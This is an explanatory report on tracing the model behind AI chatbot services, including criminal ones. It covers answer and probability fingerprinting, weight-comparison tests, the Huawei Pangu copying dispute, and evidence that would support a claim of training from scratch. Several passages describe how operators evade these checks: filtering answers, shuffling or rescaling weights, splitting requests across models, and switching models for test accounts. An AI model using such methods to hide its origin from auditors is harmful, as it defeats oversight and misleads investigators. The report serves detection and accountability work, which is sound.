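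These errors usually come from distillation. If some of the teacher model's answers include the words "I am ChatGPT", the student learns to repeat them. The name Gemini in Xanthorox's answers, or Grok in Kriminal's, could therefore come from a wrapper, a misleading system prompt, or a separate model trained on Gemini's or Grok's answers. Even if a seller did pretrain a model, distilling a well-known one into it could make the chatbot's answers contradict the advertising.

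Wrong names can still be useful, because a model tends to give the same wrong name each time. Pasquini and colleagues got the most consistent answers by asking who had created the model, since system prompts changed these answers less than they changed answers about the model's name. An investigator can compare the answer with those of known models, whether or not it is true.

### Tests that need only answers

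LLMmap, a test by Pasquini and colleagues, identifies the model behind a chatbot by sending it eight questions. They chose questions that models answer differently from one another but that each model answers consistently under different system prompts. Some ask about the model's maker or training, some are harmful requests meant to show how it words a refusal, and others raise a moral question or mix several languages. Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network picks the most likely model.

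The network was trained on answers from 42 models and identified the right one 95.3% of the time, even with system prompts that were not in its training data. With only three questions, it was right about 90% of the time. Among these models, accuracy was lowest for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because the network confused it with Smaug, a version that another company had trained further. For models that were not in the training data but had a stored fingerprint, accuracy was 81%.

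Finding the parent of an altered model is harder than recognizing a known one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five and among the top three for 11. Developers of a competing method ran this test, but it resembles an investigation of a criminal service more than recognizing a known model does, because such a service may well run an altered model.

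Removing a model's refusals probably makes it even harder to identify. The wording of refusals was one of the best clues in LLMmap, and a model that no longer refuses doesn't provide it. An investigator would need fingerprints of the altered versions, and 10a Labs counted thousands of such versions.

An operator can also interfere with these tests. Pasquini and colleagues tried a filter that replaced a chatbot's whole answer if it contained a company name or a standard refusal phrase. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The researchers regained most of it by asking other kinds of questions. Even ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, worked if they sent enough of them. Blocking all of these would make the chatbot useless to customers.

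Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a narrower question: do a service and a known model produce the same range of answers? The investigator sends the same prompts to both many times, because a model's answers vary. The test then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

P is the known model's set of answers, Q is the service's, and S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions where their tokens or characters match. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, so D is close to zero. To check whether a large D could be due to chance, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often D is at least as large.

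With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77.4% of the time across several models and changes. It almost always detected a switch to a completely different model, but it caught only about three-quarters of the switches within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

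The test is almost too sensitive for tracing criminal services. It often detected further training on only 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A hidden system prompt could also make a model fail to match the original. A service that doesn't match the original Mistral model may therefore still be running Mistral with a new prompt or with its refusals removed. The measured distance between two models' answers is more helpful than whether they match, because models from the same family tend to give more similar answers than models of the same size from different families.

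*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies both tests to unofficial resellers, which advertise a famous model and may deliver another. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official ones on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The researchers warn that passing wouldn't prove that a service delivers the advertised model either, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

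Investigators can also check a seller's claim about a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters from how many obscure facts a model gets right, since a small model has less room to store them. It estimated 16 billion parameters for a Qwen model that has 14 billion, 1.3 trillion for Z.ai's GLM-5, which has 744 billion, and only 4 to 6 billion for a Tencent model that has 80 billion. A low estimate would therefore be weak evidence against a seller who advertised 80 billion parameters, as Nytheon's seller did.

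### Tests that use output probabilities

Before writing each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Some providers return these probabilities with the text. They are much more informative than the text alone, because two models that both write "bank" may have given the word very different probabilities.

The scores also contain information about the model's weights, because the model's final layer calculates them from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Llama 3 8B, for example, calculates a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary from only 4,096 internal numbers. Its scores can therefore vary in at most 4,096 independent ways, which depend on the final layer's weights. Pasquini and colleagues describe a method by Yang and Wu that uses 300 random questions to compare these patterns in two models. Retraining the final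 layer would make the pattern less clear, but an operator can defeat the method more easily by returning only text, as chatbots on Telegram normally do.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents LLMPrint, a method with one version for services that return probabilities and another for those that don't. The researchers tested both versions on further-trained and compressed descendants of five open-weight models. They also counted false matches on descendants of the other models, which matters because a test that reported a match for everything would never miss a copy.

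Rare knowledge can also be evidence of copying. A model that assigns an unusually high probability to the correct answer to a very obscure question may have inherited that answer from another model. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which the Llama3-V project was accused of copying MiniCPM, a Chinese model. The evidence included questions about ancient Chinese characters carved on bones, which few models would have learned to read. This test works only if the accuser knows of something that hardly any other model has learned. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that unrelated models give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions, so similar answers don't prove shared weights.

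### Combining several probes

Suppose an investigator asks a service ten questions, or probes, to find out whether it runs a particular model. If it does, each answer has a 0.9 probability of matching that model's usual answer. If it runs some other model, the probability is 0.2.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the candidate is right, divided by its probability if the candidate is wrong. A match multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and a mismatch by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. If the probes are independent, the total for k matches out of ten is:

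ratio = 4.5ᵏ × 0.125¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Matches out of ten | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 3.4 million |
| 9 | About 95,000 |
| 8 | About 2,600 |
| 7 | 73 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.06 |

The odds after the test equal this ratio multiplied by the odds before it. With 1,000 equally plausible models, each starts at odds of 1 to 999. Eight matches raise these to only about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. Ten matches raise them to about 3,400 to 1, if the assumptions hold.

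Independence is the easiest assumption to violate. If all ten probes are versions of "who made you?", one line in the system prompt can determine every answer. Ten matches then provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 4.5 instead of 3.4 million. Getting the same model name in ten conversations shows that the chatbot is consistent but is only weak evidence that the name is correct.

The calculation also assumes that one model gives all the answers. Suppose the service randomly sends half of its requests to the candidate and half to another model. Each probe then matches with a probability of 0.55, so five or six matches are the most likely results. Five matches would count 18 to 1 against the candidate, even though it answers half the requests. If the service instead sends conversation to one model and code to another, as Kriminal's code suggested, ten conversational probes can't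 identify the model that writes the malware. This problem is common. Lin and colleagues, in their study of uncensored models, found 543 underlying models across 188 websites, an average of almost three per site. Only 173 of the 543 were uncensored open-weight models, so even a service that advertises uncensored chat may also run ordinary models.

The test is most misleading when the right model isn't on the list of candidates. A typical unrelated model matches each probe with a probability of 0.2, but a close relative of the candidate might match with a probability of 0.85. Ten matches then favor the candidate over its relative by less than 2 to 1. If the service runs the relative and it isn't on the list, the investigator gets a high ratio for the wrong model. The same error can occur if the seller built an original model by distilling the candidate. If that model matches each probe with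 a probability of 0.7, ten matches favor the candidate over it by only about 12 to 1. Good results from comparing answers therefore usually identify a family of models, but they don't show which member the service runs or whether it runs a model distilled from one.

### Tests that compare weights

Comparing a model's weights with those of its suspected parent allows much more certain conclusions, but investigators rarely have the weights of the model behind a service. They would need a leak, a police seizure or the seller's cooperation to get them. They would also need the parent's weights, so if the suspected parent were Claude or Gemini, for example, only the company that owns that model could make the comparison.

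*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and reordering them, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. In a model trained from random weights, which unit ends up in which position is a matter of chance. Two separately trained models should therefore be no more alike, position by position, than they would be if the units of one were shuffled.

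In the simplest form of the test, the researcher makes many shuffled copies of one model and compares each with the other model. The p-value, the probability of such a close resemblance arising by chance, is:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test that can produce much smaller p-values without thousands of copies. Among 210 pairs of models, their tests identified all 69 related pairs. These included Llama 2 and Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

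A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units of the stolen model, which is easy and doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that first matches up the corresponding units of the two models. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on parts of models, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

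*REEF* (2024) introduced a test that compares the activity inside two models instead of their weights. The researcher runs both models on the same texts and records their internal numbers in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting the average of each column, the similarity in its simplest form is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA (centered kernel alignment) is close to 1 if texts that are similar inside one model are also similar inside the other. Shuffling the units doesn't affect it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents this as an advantage over weight comparisons, which it describes as vulnerable to further training, pruning (removing parts of a model) and merging.

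More recent results don't support this. Good models learn many of the same things about language, so their internal activity can be similar even if they have no common ancestor. *FNF* (2026) reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models, and Zhang and Goldstein found scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In their benchmark comparison, three methods that use weights did better than REEF:

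| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related models found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the model's error responds to changes | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weights and input tokens | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Numbers that represent each token | 100% | 100% |

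MDIR is Zhang and Goldstein's own method. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. MDIR takes the tokens that two models share and finds the rotation that best lines up their embeddings. For related models this is close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering, while for unrelated models it is random. The p-value is approximately:

ln p ≈ ln(n!) − c² ÷ 2

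Here n is the length of an embedding, and c, which is at most n, measures how close the rotation is to a reordering. The term ln(n!) corrects for trying every possible order.

To test the method, Zhang and Goldstein deleted all the embeddings of a small Qwen model, with n = 896, and retrained it with a different vocabulary. Under the formula, c must exceed about 102 to count as a match. After 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, c was 94.5, too low to detect the relationship. After 12 billion, it was 326, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. They also tried to hide a model's origin by adding random noise to its embeddings. Enough noise to reduce its exam score to the level of guessing barely changed c, so adding noise would make a stolen model useless before it hid the model's origin.

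Pruned and partly copied models are also traceable. MDIR correctly showed that the developers of SOLAR-10.7B had built it by joining the first 24 layers of a Mistral model to its last 24. People usually merge models that share an ancestor. MDIR can identify that ancestor, but it can't yet reconstruct the merged model's full lineage.

A match can also be fake. HuRef's result depends partly on which input tokens the tester chooses, and *SELF* (2025) shows that some tokens can make Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy of Llama 2 7B. A dishonest accuser could search for such tokens, so the accused should be able to repeat the test with inputs the accuser didn't choose.

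### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its Ascend chips. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model by turning it into a mixture of experts and continuing its training.

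Their method, listed as PDF in the table above, compares two models' attention matrices, the blocks of weights that help relate tokens to one another. Each layer has four. For each kind of matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

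The group had some good supporting evidence. Its method matched a documented upcycled model to its parent, and the curves for the network's feed-forward layers were also very similar in Pangu and Qwen. TMTPost (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a 2024 Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's research lab denied the accusation a day after it appeared. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had properly licensed and labeled the open-source parts of its code. This reasonably explains the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

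The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It reduces billions of weights to a few curves with several dozen points each, and similar designs and training recipes might produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues compared only about a dozen models, and some pairs of different-sized Qwen models scored as high as 0.9. They did not estimate how often unrelated models would reach 0.927. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the measure in *Who Built This Model?*, a study of more than 110 pairs. It gave high scores to models with a shared base but did poorly at separating unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series. However, it was 99.6% accurate in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, so it does have some value.

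The accusers were also hard to assess. TMTPost describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and somebody deleted the analysis from GitHub. The paper gives Pangu's claimed training text as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Despite these problems, anyone could download the weights and test them again. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin" in a February 2026 version of their paper.

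Both models in this dispute were public and both companies were known, but the dispute still ended without agreement. Huawei could have strengthened its case considerably by letting outsiders examine early stages of its model's training. A criminal seller's model would be much harder to judge, because investigators would normally have no weights to compare.

### What a failed match leaves open

A strong match between two models' weights shows that they share an origin, and release dates usually suggest which came first. In theory, two developers could separately train models from the same random starting weights and MDIR would report a match, but this is extremely unlikely if the seller chose new random weights, as claimed. A match between answers is weaker evidence because distillation can also produce it.

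Finding no match doesn't show that a seller trained a model from scratch. The comparison may have left out the parent model because it is private, its developer never released the weights, or nobody thought to include it. The seller may also have disguised the weights. *FNF* describes how reordering and rescaling them can evade direct comparison without changing the model's answers. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that a more general rotation could hide a copy from the main version of MDIR, so they don't treat a negative result on the embeddings as proof that two models are unrelated.

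Even a perfect test against every public model would rule out only those models as parents. It would also miss distillation, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student model as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights.

### Evidence that would support a claim of training from scratch

A seller who had really pretrained a model would have records of the process. Each kind of record supports part of the claim, and a seller could forge each of them with more or less effort:

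| Evidence | What it would support | How a seller could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The model exists and matches no known parent | Disguise a copied model, or show one model and sell access to another |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The weights developed gradually from a random start | Add noise to a copied model, or pass off another developer's checkpoints |
| Training logs | A run had the claimed length, speed and interruptions | Write false logs, or edit those from a different run |
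| Data records | The seller had enough text and knew what was in it | List a public collection that the seller never used |
| Computing bills | Somebody paid for enough GPU time | Fake an invoice, or use a real one for other work |

Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, are the best of these. The seller could also disclose the random seed, the number that software uses to generate the starting weights. An investigator could then recreate those weights and compare them with the first checkpoint. If the model was trained from scratch, its final version should still show a link to the starting weights but none to any public model.

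A forger could make a plausible false checkpoint by adding noise to an existing model. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment, a Llama model with heavy noise in its embeddings performed as badly as an untrained one but still showed a strong link to the original. It would be much harder to forge a series in which training turns each checkpoint into the next. The investigator could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training with the seller's data and settings, then check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Small differences would be normal, because GPUs don't always round numbers in the same way. Repeating 1% of the 8-billion-parameter run would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $14,000 at the October rental price.

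Training logs are the easiest evidence to fake because they are just text, but they can expose careless lies. The speed, number of GPUs and length of the run have to agree with the amount of training text, and a long run without a single crash would be suspicious. A detailed account isn't proof either. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report, and readers could not tell from the report alone who was right.

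Training data records are more convincing if the seller can show the exact order of the training text, because an investigator needs that order to repeat part of the run. The records can't rule out a copied starting point, since anyone can continue training someone else's model on the same text. Bills are most useful if the cloud provider confirms them and the dates match the logs. Even then, the seller may have used the GPU time to serve customers or train something else.

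The cheapest convincing way to fake training from scratch might be to pretrain a small model for $20,000, hand over its genuine checkpoints, logs and bills, and then connect customers to a better model that somebody else made. To catch this, an investigator would have to run the disclosed weights under the service's own system prompt and settings, and use the method of Gao and colleagues to check whether customers get the same answers. The investigator would also need to send the test questions from ordinary customer accounts, so that the seller couldn't recognize them and switch models.
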